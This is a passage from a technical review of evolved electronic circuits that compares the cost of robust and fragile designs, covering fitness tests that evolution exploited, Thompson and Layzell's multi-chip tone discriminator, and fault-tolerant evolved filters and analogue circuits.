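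The formula covers differences between chips, which a manufacturer can detect before sale, but it doesn't work for temperature. A circuit that fails above 40 °C fails on all five chips at the same time, so buying five doesn't help.

### Why real designs can break the inequality

C0, CR and CF are the lowest costs in sets of designs that are far too large to check. Researchers have only a few designs that a person or a program found, and each one gives only an upper limit on the lowest cost. If a fragile evolved circuit has 60 cells, C0 is at most 60. If another search then finds a robust circuit with 40 cells, CR is at most 40, and so is C0. The robust circuit is smaller than the fragile one only because the first search missed a better design, so the inequality still holds.

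For the tone discriminator, if a real layout confirmed the estimate that a conventional rival with flip-flops needs 21 cells, then C0 and CR would both be at most 21 for circuits allowed to use flip-flops, and the evolved circuit's 32 cells would be a poor estimate of either. In general, the measured difference between a fragile and a robust design can be too large, too small or negative. Running each search several times with the same amount of computing makes the comparison fairer, but it still compares two upper limits.

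A rule can lower the cost of what a search finds if it removes bad candidates and keeps enough good ones, though it can't lower the lowest possible cost. Stoica and colleagues used such a rule when they evolved logic gates from individual transistors. A transistor's controlling terminal, also called the gate, is insulated and draws almost no steady current. An input connected to one of the other two terminals, the source or the drain, has to supply current, which can degrade the output of the circuit that drives it. Stoica and colleagues allowed inputs to connect only to the insulated terminals, which cut the time needed to evolve gates that can drive one another by almost an order of magnitude.

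Restricting a circuit's form in this way was faster than testing its behaviour by making every candidate drive a copy of itself. When Stoica and colleagues evolved the NAND/NOR gate that they later had manufactured, they used that test only to check the finished circuit. The rule may have had a drawback, since it excludes pass-transistor logic, a conventional style that feeds inputs into sources and drains and often saves transistors.

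Žaloudek and Sekanina restricted their search further. They used the insulated-terminal rule and also banned some connections that weaken a signal. For instance, an n-type transistor could not connect to the supply because it passes a high voltage poorly. These rules left mostly reasonable designs, so a crude simulator with six signal levels was good enough for the search. On a four-input NOR gate, it ran about 209 times faster than SPICE, the standard detailed circuit simulator. Earlier researchers had mostly evolved simple two-input gates from transistors, but Žaloudek and Sekanina evolved a full adder, which adds three one-bit numbers.

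One of their rules was too strict. It let only the circuit's own inputs control transistors, so no circuit could contain an inverter. No AND gate can satisfy all of their rules, so in the terms used here its CF was infinite, and the researchers had to add an inverter to the output by hand. The evolved full adders and multiplexers that worked in SPICE also had more transistors than the conventional ones. Their success was a ten-transistor circuit that acts as NAND or NOR depending on a control signal, compared with 14 transistors for a version made of a NAND gate, a NOR gate and a multiplexer. But 14 is an easy baseline to beat, because the circuit outputs the opposite of the majority of its three inputs, and the carry stage of a well-known textbook adder also does that with ten transistors.

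Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson objected to a different kind of restriction, in which researchers gave the search large ready-made blocks instead of gates. Swapping a large block changes a circuit's behaviour a great deal, so there are fewer small improvements to follow, and in the extreme case the search is no better than random guessing. Rules about where a wire may go cause less of this problem because they still allow small changes.

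### Savings that come from an incomplete test

A fitness test only samples the specification, so a circuit can pass without meeting the specification. Let CT be the lowest cost of any circuit that passes the test. If the test accepts every correct circuit, CT is at most C0, and the difference is a measurement error. A better test removes this apparent saving without any real loss, because the lower-cost circuit never met the specification.

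The most famous case is an oscillator that turned out to be a radio. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe experiments in which Layzell evolved oscillators from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz, without any capacitors to set the timing. The fitness for frequencies above 60 Hz was

fitness = *a* + *k* (*f*min / *f*max) (*f*target − | *f*target − *f* |)

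where *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a constant. Below 60 Hz only the amplitude counted, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains could not pass for oscillation. The amplitude term rewarded any output, even noise. Layzell needed it because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and rewarding only real oscillation had given the search nothing to start from.

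Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only 10 to 50 millivolts at a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The test took 20 samples 100 microseconds apart, and the signals were stable enough over those 2 milliseconds to score well. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, connected through an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. A hand held near many of the non-oscillating circuits raised their output voltage.

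A radio of this kind may need fewer parts than an oscillator, but that doesn't show that an oscillator can be built with fewer parts, because the radio did not oscillate stably even in the room where it evolved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story and says that such cheating was possible only because the circuit evolved in a physical medium and not in a simplified simulation. That is true of the radio waves, but the amplitude term that rewarded noise could also mislead a search in a simulator.

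A different gap in the test affected oscillators from Bell Labs. According to *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), these circuits, evolved on FPGAs, came close to their target frequencies, but only by aliasing a harmonic (a whole multiple of the target). Aliasing can make two frequencies look the same when a test samples the signal only at intervals. If the target is 100 kHz and the test takes 400,000 samples a second, a 100 kHz wave advances a quarter of a cycle between samples and a 500 kHz wave advances one and a quarter cycles, so the samples are identical. An engineer who needed 100 kHz would have to add a frequency divider, and the comparison should include its area. Bird and Layzell avoided this error by using a converter to turn frequency into a voltage before the computer sampled it. Counting pulses over a whole second leaves another gap, because the count doesn't show whether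 the pulses are evenly spaced. The unsteady oscillator of Whitley and colleagues received the maximum score because its output dipped the right number of times, though at irregular intervals.

Stoica and colleagues describe three gates that worked only under the conditions of their tests:

- An OR gate gave the right output when the four input combinations came in the order used during evolution. Its output fell very slowly in other sequences, because the test had never required it to fall.
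- A NAND gate was correct when its inputs changed within microseconds and wrong when they changed over seconds. Gates of this type depend on stored charge that drains away.
- An AND gate worked when it drove a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage was degraded when it drove a copy of itself. Its inputs connected to sources and drains.

A better test for the OR gate needs a sequence of only seven input combinations, compared with four in the original test. Of the twelve possible input changes, six should change the output, and the sequence covers all of these. The other six should leave the output high, but the sequence skips them, so it would miss a brief false pulse during one of those changes.

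The AND gate is a borderline case. Its failure to drive another logic gate could count as a lack of robustness, because the load is part of the operating envelope, but a logic gate that can't do this is hardly usable even in nominal conditions. Any saving in transistors came from drawing current from the circuits before it.

Such errors can be common. All 100 of Žaloudek and Sekanina's runs for the NAND/NOR circuit reached a perfect score in the fast simulator, but only 33% of the results worked in SPICE. Most of the failures were wrong for a single input combination. The gap was wider when the researchers demanded small circuits:

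| Circuit | Transistor limit | Runs with a perfect score | Runs that also worked in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 15 | 100% | 49% |
| Multiplexer | 8 | 95% | 19% |
| Full adder | 30 | 85% | 20% |
| Full adder | 25 | 40% | 5% |
| Full adder | 23 | 10% | 0% |
| Full adder | 21 | 5% | 0% |

According to the fast simulator, evolution had found full adders with at most 21 transistors, but none of the three adders from the two tightest limits worked in SPICE. That is a small sample, from only 20 runs per limit, but the multiplexers show the same trend with 100 runs per limit. A search under pressure to save transistors tends to do so in ways that a weak test doesn't catch.

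A researcher can tell a false saving from a fragile one by running a fuller test with the same chip, temperature and surroundings. The radio and the aliased oscillators fail this test. Some of Layzell's genuine oscillators pass it but are still fragile. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and other oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These circuits met the specification in their original conditions, so whatever it takes to make them reliable counts as part of the cost of robustness.

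In one of Layzell's earlier experiments, a circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been using the instrument's 10-million-ohm input as a path to ground. The circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, so an accurate count of its parts would include one more resistor.

### Physical effects as legitimate resources

Bird and Layzell see the radio as more than a failure. They argue that it is one of only two devices that have built their own sensors by putting existing parts to a new use, roughly as natural evolution does. They also argue that a simulation could not have produced it, because nobody had planned for radio waves. Restricting the search, they write, would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out such discoveries.

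The other device is Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear of 1958. Pask, a British cybernetician, put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. The only reward was more current, which allowed more growth. Vibration, magnetic fields, temperature and acidity affected the threads. In about half a day, Pask trained one assembly to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

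Conventional engineers also use effects that digital designers suppress. Dynamic memory, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a charge that leaks away within about a second. The NAND gate above has the same weakness, but in dynamic memory it is harmless because the computer must rewrite each bit before its charge is lost. Engineers also use ring oscillators as thermometers inside FPGAs, because the oscillators' frequency drifts with temperature. *Evolving oscillators in silico* suggests that sensitivity to temperature and to the individual chip, though bad for ordinary products, could be useful for adaptive computing.

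Whether an effect is a resource or a defect therefore depends on the specification, and C0 and CR can be defined for a thermometer as well as for a clock. But a device still has to be reliable under a new specification. *RO-SVD* (2024) describes a copyright-protection scheme that identifies hardware by small differences between ring oscillators. The scheme relies on variation between chips, but the oscillators also depend strongly on temperature. It has to separate each device's lasting pattern from noise so that the identifier stays the same when the temperature changes. Similarly, Layzell's radio could count as a detector of nearby computers only after someone had tested which computers it detects, and from how far away.

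## Selecting for robustness across chips and temperatures

Thompson tested his idea of scoring circuits under varied conditions on the tone discriminator task, first in 1998 and again with Layzell in 2000. These experiments are the most direct test of whether evolution can make a circuit robust without following an engineer's design rules.

### The hypotheses at stake

Between the two experiments, Thompson and colleagues set out three hypotheses in *Explorations in design space*:

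1. Conventional design methods work within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it.
2. Evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the regions outside, so they might find better designs there.
3. Evolutionary algorithms can in practice produce designs that lie outside the conventional regions and are in some sense better.

They concluded from the robot controller and the original tone discriminator that hypotheses 1 and 2 are true. They called hypothesis 3 a good working hypothesis and wrote that radically unconventional circuits of practical use were "in sight". Their caution about hypothesis 3 was justified, because although the tone discriminator was certainly unconventional, few engineers would call a circuit better if it works properly over a range of only about 10 °C.

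Thompson and colleagues therefore also presented a strategy for evolving robustness tailored to the task, the circuit and the medium, whereas digital design rules protect all circuits in much the same way. Tailored robustness might sacrifice less of the gains from exploiting physics, because a circuit needs protection only where a disturbance would change its output. If a circuit only has to separate two tones that differ in frequency by a factor of ten, a 20% drift in an internal delay may do no harm.

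### Five chips at the limits of the envelope

According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, specified seven conditions that affected the performance of the circuit from the original experiment: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, the chip's packaging, the electronics around it, the output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of that experiment further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of these conditions.

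Five chips can cover only a small part of such an envelope. If each of the seven conditions had just two limits, there would be 2^7 = 128 combinations, and five chips test five of them. The evolved circuits therefore also had to work in combinations not tested during evolution, and nothing guaranteed that they would.

Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in "four out of five cases", without defining a case. They describe one population evolving on five chips, so the phrase probably means four of the five chips, not four of five separate runs. If so, the experiment was a partial success. Good behaviour on four chips under different conditions was a clear improvement on the original circuit, which had lost performance on any other chip. But a circuit that fails on one chip in five is not robust across the envelope. Gordon and Bentley also give no scores or cell counts,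 so it is unclear whether the circuit grew as it became more reliable.

The starting population may have limited what evolution could find. It came from the end of the original run and already separated the tones well, but its members descended from a circuit that stored the length of a pulse in some unidentified physical effect. Small mutations were more likely to make such a circuit less sensitive to temperature than to replace its mechanism.

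Gordon and Bentley contrast this result, where a sample of operating conditions was at least partly enough, with Miller and Thomson's failed attempt to evolve a three-bit multiplier from a sample of its input combinations. One likely reason for the difference is that neighbouring temperatures usually have similar effects on a circuit, so success at 0 °C and 60 °C is some evidence about 30 °C. Getting some rows of a multiplication table right is weaker evidence about the other rows. Imamura, Foster and Krings, whose work Gordon and Bentley also review, found that testing only a sample of inputs worked worst for functions where every test case carries the same amount of information, as in the multiplier. They expected it to work better for functions with many input combinations for which the output does not matter.

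### Scoring a circuit by its worst chip

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) started again with a new search. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the set-up in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report from the University of São Paulo. Each candidate ran on four XC6216 chips at the same time, which takes no longer than testing on one. The chips differed in manufacturer, interface, temperature and power supply, and the candidate occupied a different region of 10 by 10 cells on each.

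Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock from a crystal outside the chips. Evolution could set ten multiplexers in each cell, one of which determines whether the cell outputs the result of its logic directly or the value held in its flip-flop. Evolution could therefore make a cell respond immediately or wait for the clock. A circuit could be fully clocked, fully unclocked or a mixture, and no rule favoured any of these.

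The test consisted of 100-millisecond bursts of the two tones in random order, with equal numbers of each. For chip *c*, the score was

*E*(*c*) = (1/2*T*) | Σ *i*(1 kHz) − Σ *i*(10 kHz) | − *P*(*c*)

where *T* is the number of bursts, *i* is the integrator's reading for a burst on that chip, and *P*(*c*) is a penalty for unwanted changes in the output. The fitness of the circuit was its lowest score on any chip:

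*F* = min(*E*(1), *E*(2), *E*(3), *E*(4))

Using the minimum score instead of the average can change which circuit is selected. Suppose one circuit scores 0.95 on three chips and 0.35 on the fourth, while another scores 0.75 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.75, but the second survives because it has the higher minimum, even though it performs worse on three of the four chips. Jin and Branke (2005), who surveyed evolutionary search under uncertainty, note that a solution's quality and its robustness usually trade off in this way.

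The penalty deals with faults that an average voltage hides. A false pulse of one microsecond changes the average over a 100-millisecond burst by only 0.001%, and a thousand such pulses change it by 1%. Thompson and Layzell therefore counted how often the output fell from high to low during each burst:

*P*(*c*) = (*w*/2*T*) Σ max(*R* − 1, 0)

*R* is the count for one burst, with a maximum of 255, and *w* is a weight. The first fall in each burst is not penalized, presumably because the output may have to fall once when the tone changes. The search began with *w* at zero. Early circuits that respond to frequency at all may have very noisy outputs, as the ancestors of the original discriminator did, and a heavy penalty could have eliminated them before they improved.

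This rule is much stricter than a test on one chip, but it has two gaps. First, the vertical bars discard the sign separately for each chip, so a circuit could score well on two chips even if its output was high for the 1 kHz tone on one and low for the same tone on the other. Nobody could use such a circuit as one design, though there is no report that this happened. Second, the rule rewards a mutation that exploits a quirk of one chip if that chip currently has the lowest score. A circuit could in principle collect different quirks that make it work on all four chips and on no others. This is much less likely than depending on one chip's quirks, because the same configuration has to suit all four, but only tests on new chips can rule it out.

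### A search with one parent

The original experiment bred 50 circuits in each generation, but Thompson and Layzell kept only one. They used random search to find a first parent that did better than a trivial circuit. The program then made each variant with three random changes. For each change, it picked one of the 100 cells at random, then one of that cell's multiplexers at random, and set it to select a different input. According to Silva and Floriano's slides, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (2009), the program undid the changes if the variant was worse than its parent and otherwise continued the search from the variant. An observer decided when to stop. Each step changed only a few settings, which helped because some of the chips had a slow serial connection.

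A search with one parent seems likely to get stuck at the first circuit that no small change improves. Neutral mutations, which change the configuration without changing the score, can prevent this. If the search accepts them, it can drift through many equally good circuits until it reaches one that a small change can improve. Gordon and Bentley call a connected set of equally good circuits a neutral network. They report that the population in the original experiment had drifted along neutral networks, and that fitness was still rising when the run ended, long after the population had become nearly uniform. They also describe Vassilev and Miller's work on the three-bit multiplier, in which banning neutral mutations made the search less effective.

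Neutral mutations should be common in this experiment because many of the region's 1,000 multiplexers belong to cells that do not affect the output. Scoring by the worst chip also makes some mutations neutral, since a change in a better chip's score leaves *F* the same unless that chip becomes the worst. The drawback is that improving three chips does not raise *F* until the fourth improves too.

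### How the evolved circuit performed

Silva and Floriano report that the final circuit worked well on all the chips and under all the conditions Thompson and Layzell tried. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition, and it still worked when they cooled it to −50 °C. The original circuit had begun to make errors at 23.5 °C. The final circuit's one weakness was that it took a few cycles of the input to respond to a change of tone, while the original had needed only a single pulse.

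These results are impressive, though they leave some of the envelope untested. Silva and Floriano do not give an upper temperature limit or distinguish chips used during evolution from new ones. They also do not mention tones other than 1 and 10 kHz, although the original circuit had ample margin for inaccurate tones.

The range of input frequencies matters because the new circuit's central mechanism, made of three cells, behaves as an oscillator that the input starts and stops. With one tone, the oscillator changes state an odd number of times and ends in the opposite state from where it began, while with the other it ends where it began. On its own, this would produce an output that stays constant for one tone and alternates with every cycle for the other. The remaining cells mainly delay a feedback signal, which corrects the alternation and produces a steady level for both tones.

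Selection for robustness protects only against the variations in the test. Thompson and Layzell varied the chips and their surroundings but kept the two tones the same. A counter with a threshold can tolerate large errors in the tones, but a mechanism that depends on whether a number is odd or even might be upset by a much smaller error if the number grows with the length of the pulse. Whether the evolved circuit had this weakness is an open question.

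### A digital circuit that no designer would draw

The circuit used the clock. Thompson and Layzell also reproduced its behaviour in PSpice, a widely used simulation program, using purely digital components with only two signal levels and a delay from input to output. They did this without fine-tuning the simulation's settings. The original circuit had never separated the tones in a digital simulation.

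The clock helps explain why exact delays mattered so little. At 6 MHz, one period lasts about 167 nanoseconds, and a cell responds in less than 5, so a signal can cross more than 30 cells between ticks. Even if temperature or a slow chip increased every delay by half, a signal could still cross more than 20. A path that begins and ends at flip-flops therefore gives the same result over a wide range of conditions. The crystal also provides a steady measure of time, which the original circuit lacked.

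In other respects, the circuit was not a normal digital design. Gordon and Bentley report that the simulated waveforms contained many transients, which are brief changes in a signal before it settles. The usual design rules make transients harmless, but evolution did not have to follow those rules. Thompson concluded that evolution can find digital circuits that people would not design, but that still work within the digital abstraction and so share its robustness.

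The simulation supports the digital part of this conclusion fairly well, because a program with two signal levels would not have reproduced a circuit that relied on intermediate voltages, stray capacitance or interference between wires. However, the circuit did not fully follow the digital rules. The simulator gave warnings that the input of a flip-flop in one cell, which received a feedback signal, was changing too close to a clock tick. This breaks the timing rule and makes the stored value uncertain. Engineers face the same problem wherever an outside signal enters a clocked circuit, and they usually pass the signal through two flip-flops in a row to make errors very rare. The evolved circuit ran for a day without a visible error, so it apparently tolerated uncertain values in that cell or seldom produced them.

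Gordon and Bentley describe mixtrinsic evolution, in which Stoica and colleagues test some circuits of each generation in hardware and others in simulation, so that only designs that work in both do well over time. Thompson and Layzell did not use the simulator for selection, but still evolved a circuit that worked in both. This is what one would expect if selection across varied chips removes dependence on effects that a digital simulator leaves out.

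Building the circuit in a different technology would be a stronger test. When Thompson and Layzell copied the original discriminator with separate multiplexer chips, the copy failed. If the 2000 circuit is fully digital, a similar copy with suitable flip-flops and a 6 MHz clock should work.

Simulation was far too slow to replace the hardware during the search. On a 233 MHz Pentium, PSpice took more than 60,000 times as long as the real circuit, so simulating one second of operation took almost 17 hours. Simulation also did not make the circuit easy to understand. The simulator shows every signal, but it can still be hard to say what each cell contributes. Silva and Floriano go too far, though, when they claim in their slides that nobody can explain exactly why the circuit works, because those signals are available and their own report describes the central mechanism.

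### Did selection for robustness cause the digital behaviour?

Selecting for robustness across chips could plausibly sacrifice the gains from exploiting physics, because a circuit does well on its worst chip only if it depends on properties that all the chips share. The cells' logic functions and the clock frequency are the same on every chip, but stray capacitance and exact delays vary. Selection across chips should therefore move evolution towards the properties that the manufacturer guarantees, which are mostly digital.

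The experiments do not isolate this cause, however, because several things changed between them:

| Experiment | Clock | Chips | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, 1996 | None | 1 | 50 random strings |
| Thompson, 1998 | None | 5 | Final population of the 1996 run |
| Thompson and Layzell, 2000 | 6 MHz, optional | 4 | One circuit from a random search |

The comparison lacks a search with a clock on a single chip. If that search also produced digital circuits, the clock alone would be enough to explain them. This is a real possibility because a clock makes the task much easier. In the earlier robot experiments, evolution clocked some of the signals even though no one was selecting for robustness across chips, and the robots performed worse without a clock. The use of the clock in 2000 is therefore weak evidence that robustness was the reason.

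The 1998 experiment selected for robustness without providing a clock, so if its circuits became digital, selection alone was probably the cause. If they became robust while still using the unknown physical effect, robustness does not require digital behaviour. Gordon and Bentley do not report which happened.

Digital behaviour is only one way to be robust, as Whitley and colleagues showed with a hand-made ring oscillator. Selection across chips might also find robust non-digital designs like this, particularly for tasks in which a physical quantity is useful and varies little. Thompson's one circuit shows that evolution can arrive at digital operation in an unfamiliar design when behaviour is constrained and form is not, but it is too little evidence to establish how often this happens or that robustness causes it.

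### Why the 32-cell circuit is a poor comparison

Even with an exact cell count for the circuit of 2000, comparing it with the original, whose core had 32 cells, would not show how much was sacrificed for robustness. Silva and Floriano show a diagram of the newer circuit's functional part but do not count its cells. The three cells of the central mechanism can't be used as the count, because they do not work alone.

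Unlike the original, the new circuit could use a clock and flip-flops. With a 6 MHz clock, the high half of the 10 kHz wave lasts 300 ticks and that of the 1 kHz wave lasts 3,000. A 10-bit counter sets its top bit between those two points, at tick 512, or after about 85 microseconds. The conventional design needed an estimated 21 cells without an external clock. With one, it needs about 14, because it can drop the three-cell ring oscillator and shrink its counter from 14 cells to 10. Both estimates rest on the same optimistic assumptions about layout.

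The clock therefore lowers the number of cells needed for any discriminator, fragile or robust. If the robust evolved circuit had 25 cells, for instance, it would be seven cells smaller than the original, but robustness would not have saved those cells. The cell count also leaves out the crystal, a separate component. In a larger system that already has a clock, the crystal adds almost nothing to the cost, but in a device that contains only a tone discriminator, it may cost more than the cells.

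A fair measurement would require many searches on one chip and many on several chips, all with the clock, the same amount of testing and some pressure to use few cells. The difference between the smallest circuits of each kind would estimate the increase from C0, the lowest nominal cost, to CR, the lowest robust cost. Thompson and Layzell's experiment produced only one final circuit, and single runs of this kind of search can differ a great deal by chance. Its fitness rule also did not reward small size.

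The experiment also did not compare the evolved circuit with a conventional one, either built by an engineer or evolved under the usual design rules. Silva and Floriano conclude that genetic algorithms can produce circuits that no other method can. That may be true of this arrangement of cells, but an engineer with the same clock could do the same job with a counter. As a test of the 1999 hypotheses, the experiment strengthened the case that evolution can leave the conventional regions of design space and still find a dependable circuit, but it did not show whether that circuit was better than a conventional one.

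## Size, speed and power of robust evolved circuits

Thompson and Layzell's robust tone discriminator has no fair counterpart, so we can't use it to measure how much robustness sacrifices. Other researchers came closer to a fair comparison, either by evolving circuits for the same task with and without a robustness requirement or by comparing a robust evolved circuit with a conventional design. Most counted components, but few measured speed and hardly any measured power.

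### Exploiting errors and tolerating them

The cleanest comparison comes from a simulation of imaginary gates. Miller and Hartmann started from the multiplexer, which outputs its input *a* when a control signal *c* is 0 and its input *b* when *c* is 1. They let all signals take any real value and added an error to the output:

*y* = *a*(1 − *c*) + *bc* + *mr*

Each gate has its own random number *r* between −1 and 1, and *m* sets the size of the errors in the whole circuit. If *m* is 0, the gate is an ordinary digital multiplexer. The circuit had to multiply two two-bit numbers. The program rounded each output to 0 or 1 and checked all 64 output bits, four for each of the 16 input combinations.

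In one experiment, every gate kept the same error throughout the run, much as a cell on a real chip has fixed quirks. Once a circuit was correct, the search also rewarded it for using fewer gates. Some of the resulting multipliers had six gates, whereas a purely digital version apparently needs at least seven. *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance* reports that the six-gate circuits appeared only when *m* was above 0.2, so the search needed fairly large errors to eliminate a gate.

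In another experiment, the program averaged each circuit's score over 15 sets of random errors, so a circuit could not rely on any particular set. With *m* at 0.25, the search took more than 30,000 generations on average, compared with 2,000 for gates without errors. The search did not reward small circuits, so its gate counts are a poor guide to the fewest gates a robust circuit needs. But a multiplier that works for every set of errors up to a given size must also work when all the errors are zero. It is then a purely digital circuit, which needs at least seven gates. CR, the fewest gates a robust multiplier needs, is therefore at least seven, while C0, the fewest a nominal one needs, is at most six. Robustness adds at least one gate here, or about 17%.

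Neither a poor search nor a design rule can explain that extra gate. However, Miller and Hartmann did not intend their gates to model real electronics, and six gates are enough only for favourable sets of errors. The percentage could also be quite different for a larger circuit.

Tolerating broken gates took far more hardware. When Miller and Hartmann fixed gate outputs at 1, they saw no clear difference between small circuits evolved with errors and small digital ones. The circuits evolved with errors degraded more gradually only when the search also rewarded size, up to a maximum of 30 gates. To get circuits that large, the researchers had to accept some that were not fully correct even when undamaged.

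Hartmann and Haddow (2004), in *Evolution of fault-tolerant and noise-robust digital designs*, tested evolved adders and multipliers in a simulation that included some analogue properties of real electronics. Performance fell gradually as they raised the noise and the failure rate. Gradual degradation is useful where an occasional wrong bit does little harm, as in an image. But it is weaker than robustness, because an adder that is only usually right does not meet its specification. Haddow, Hartmann and Djupdal (2007), in *Addressing the Metric Challenge*, wrote that the field needed suitable metrics for comparing evolved and traditional designs. They also conceded that the field's problems, including their own, were mostly "toy problems".

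### Filters that work with a damaged part

Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, evolved low-pass filters, which let slow signals through and block fast ones. The target was an output of 1 volt below 1 kHz and 0 volts above 2 kHz. The search could use resistors, capacitors and inductors. It scored each filter by

*f* = 1 / Σ *C* |error|

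where the sum runs over 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100 kHz, leaving out those between 1 and 2 kHz. The weight *C* is 1 for errors of up to 0.01 and 10 for larger ones.

Kim and colleagues imitated damage by adding a resistor. A resistor across a component acts as a partial short circuit, which gets worse as the resistance falls, and one in series with a component acts as a partial disconnection, which gets worse as the resistance rises. For each degree of damage, they damaged every component in turn and recorded the lowest score. Their measure of robustness is the area under the curve of these lowest scores, so a filter with one weak component can't do well. The measure leaves out the signal source and the resistors at the two ends of the circuit, which they assumed would never fail.

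This property, which Kim and colleagues call robustness, is closer to fault tolerance, because a 500-ohm resistor across a component is a much larger change than ordinary variation between parts.

Calculating the whole curve for every candidate would have taken too long, so the search tested only one or two degrees of damage. It also abandoned a candidate as soon as one test showed it was worse than every parent. Even so, evolving filters to tolerate damage took two to three times as many simulations as ordinary evolution. The table gives averages over five runs for ordinary filters and for filters evolved using the best way of choosing the two test points.

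| Damage | Search | Robustness | Highest point of the worst-case curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial short | Ordinary | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Partial short | Against damage | 3.11 | 0.18 |
| Partial disconnection | Ordinary | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Partial disconnection | Against damage | 1.23 | 0.02 |

Selecting for tolerance to short circuits worked. With a 500-ohm short across the component where it did the most damage, the best filter lost only 6.27% of the area under its frequency response, while the ordinary filter stopped filtering.

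The result for disconnections is much less impressive. The average improvement was 8%, and the scores of the five runs had a standard deviation of 0.37, four times the improvement. The best filter kept its shape, losing 3.52% when a 2,000-ohm series resistor damaged its worst component, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its output was imperfect even without damage. The table suggests how imperfect such filters were. The undamaged filter is one point on the curve, so its score can't exceed the highest point. A score of 0.02 corresponds to a weighted error of about 50. If most of the errors were large enough to count tenfold, the output was wrong by about 0.05 volts on average, or 5% of the full signal.

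Both the ordinary and the damage-tolerant filters had about nine or ten components, and Kim and colleagues concluded that robustness does not necessarily require a more complex circuit. Their experiment was not a good test of this because it limited every filter to ten nodes, the points where two or more components meet. The program also merged identical components connected in series or in parallel, which ruled out duplicating a part, the simplest way to survive damage. Since the filters could hardly grow, any drawback of damage tolerance had to appear as worse performance, and it did in the disconnection experiment.

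Kim and colleagues also searched for filters that work when intact but fail after any change, as a protection against tampering. The best filter of this kind for short circuits had very few components, and they attribute its fragility to the lack of other components that could compensate for a damaged one. This suggests that tolerance needs some extra parts, even if nine or ten are enough.

The damage-tolerant filters withstood damage better than conventional filters of similar size, though the conventional ones were not designed to survive damage. The comparison used tenth-order Butterworth and Chebyshev filters, two textbook designs that each have ten capacitors and inductors in total.

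Kim and colleagues then built four of their evolved circuits, two damage-tolerant and two tamper-evident, using the nearest standard component values, which can differ from the evolved ones by about 10%. The damage-tolerant filters still behaved much as they had in simulation at 12 frequencies between 41 Hz and 100 kHz, while the tamper-evident ones changed noticeably. All four gave 0.91 to 0.96 volts at low frequencies instead of 1 volt, probably because real inductors have some resistance. This was a useful check on variation in component values, but the researchers left a proper study of manufacturing tolerance to future work and did not vary the temperature. Component counts also don't reflect physical size. The circuits needed inductors of 180 and 220 millihenries, which the researchers had to assemble from several smaller ones.

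### Spare capacity without spare copies

The comparison with conventional design can change greatly when the search can choose how many parts to use. *Towards Smaller Single-point Failure-resilient Analog Circuits by Use of a Genetic Algorithm* (Rojec, 2023) simulated circuits that output the arctangent of an input between 0 and 10 volts. A conventional design approximates the curve with five straight segments and uses diodes to switch between them. It needs five diodes and ten resistors, and the failure of any one severely distorts the output.

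The usual remedy is to duplicate each part. Two diodes in parallel still conduct if one fails as an open circuit. Each resistor is replaced by three in parallel, each with three times the original resistance, so one such failure removes only a third of the current path. The robust conventional circuit therefore needs 10 diodes and 30 resistors.

Rojec's search scored each candidate on its undamaged error, its error after the worst single failure and the spread of its errors over all failures. It also rewarded circuits in which all the diodes affected the output. Without this, the search could lower the share of harmful failures by adding diodes that did nothing. The results depended strongly on the number of parts available:

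| Circuit | Diodes | Resistors | Error, undamaged | Error, worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with copied parts | 10 | 30 | 0.116 | 0.262 |
| Evolved, at most 12 of each part | 12 | 6 | 0.312 | 0.370 |
| Evolved, at most 6 of each part | 6 | 3 | 0.106 | 0.110 |
| Evolved, at most 4 of each part | 4 | 4 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| Evolved, at most 3 of each part | 2 | 3 | 0.497 | 0.507 |

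The best circuit has nine parts, 78% fewer than the robust conventional design, and its error after the worst failure is less than half as large. It also has fewer parts than the fragile conventional circuit. This does not mean that tolerance reduces the number of parts needed, because the nine-part circuit also sets an upper limit on C0. Nearly all the extra parts in the robust conventional design come from the rule of copying every part. A design that follows this rule needs 40 parts, while one that spreads the spare capacity over the whole circuit needs at most nine.

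The search was unreliable. With a limit of 12 parts of each kind, it could also have found the nine-part circuit, but it found only a much worse one with 18 parts. Rojec suggests that the space of possible circuits was too large and that the reward for using every diode favoured bigger circuits.

The comparison also has gaps. Rojec tested failures that disconnect a part, but not short circuits or failures of the input resistor or voltage source. The total resistance fell from 219,000 to about 20,000 ohms, which could save a lot of chip area because larger resistors take up more space. But lower resistances usually let more current flow, and there are no figures for power or for the effect of temperature. The voltage across a diode typically falls by about 2 millivolts per degree, so a change of 50 °C shifts it by about 0.1 volts, roughly the size of the circuit's whole error.

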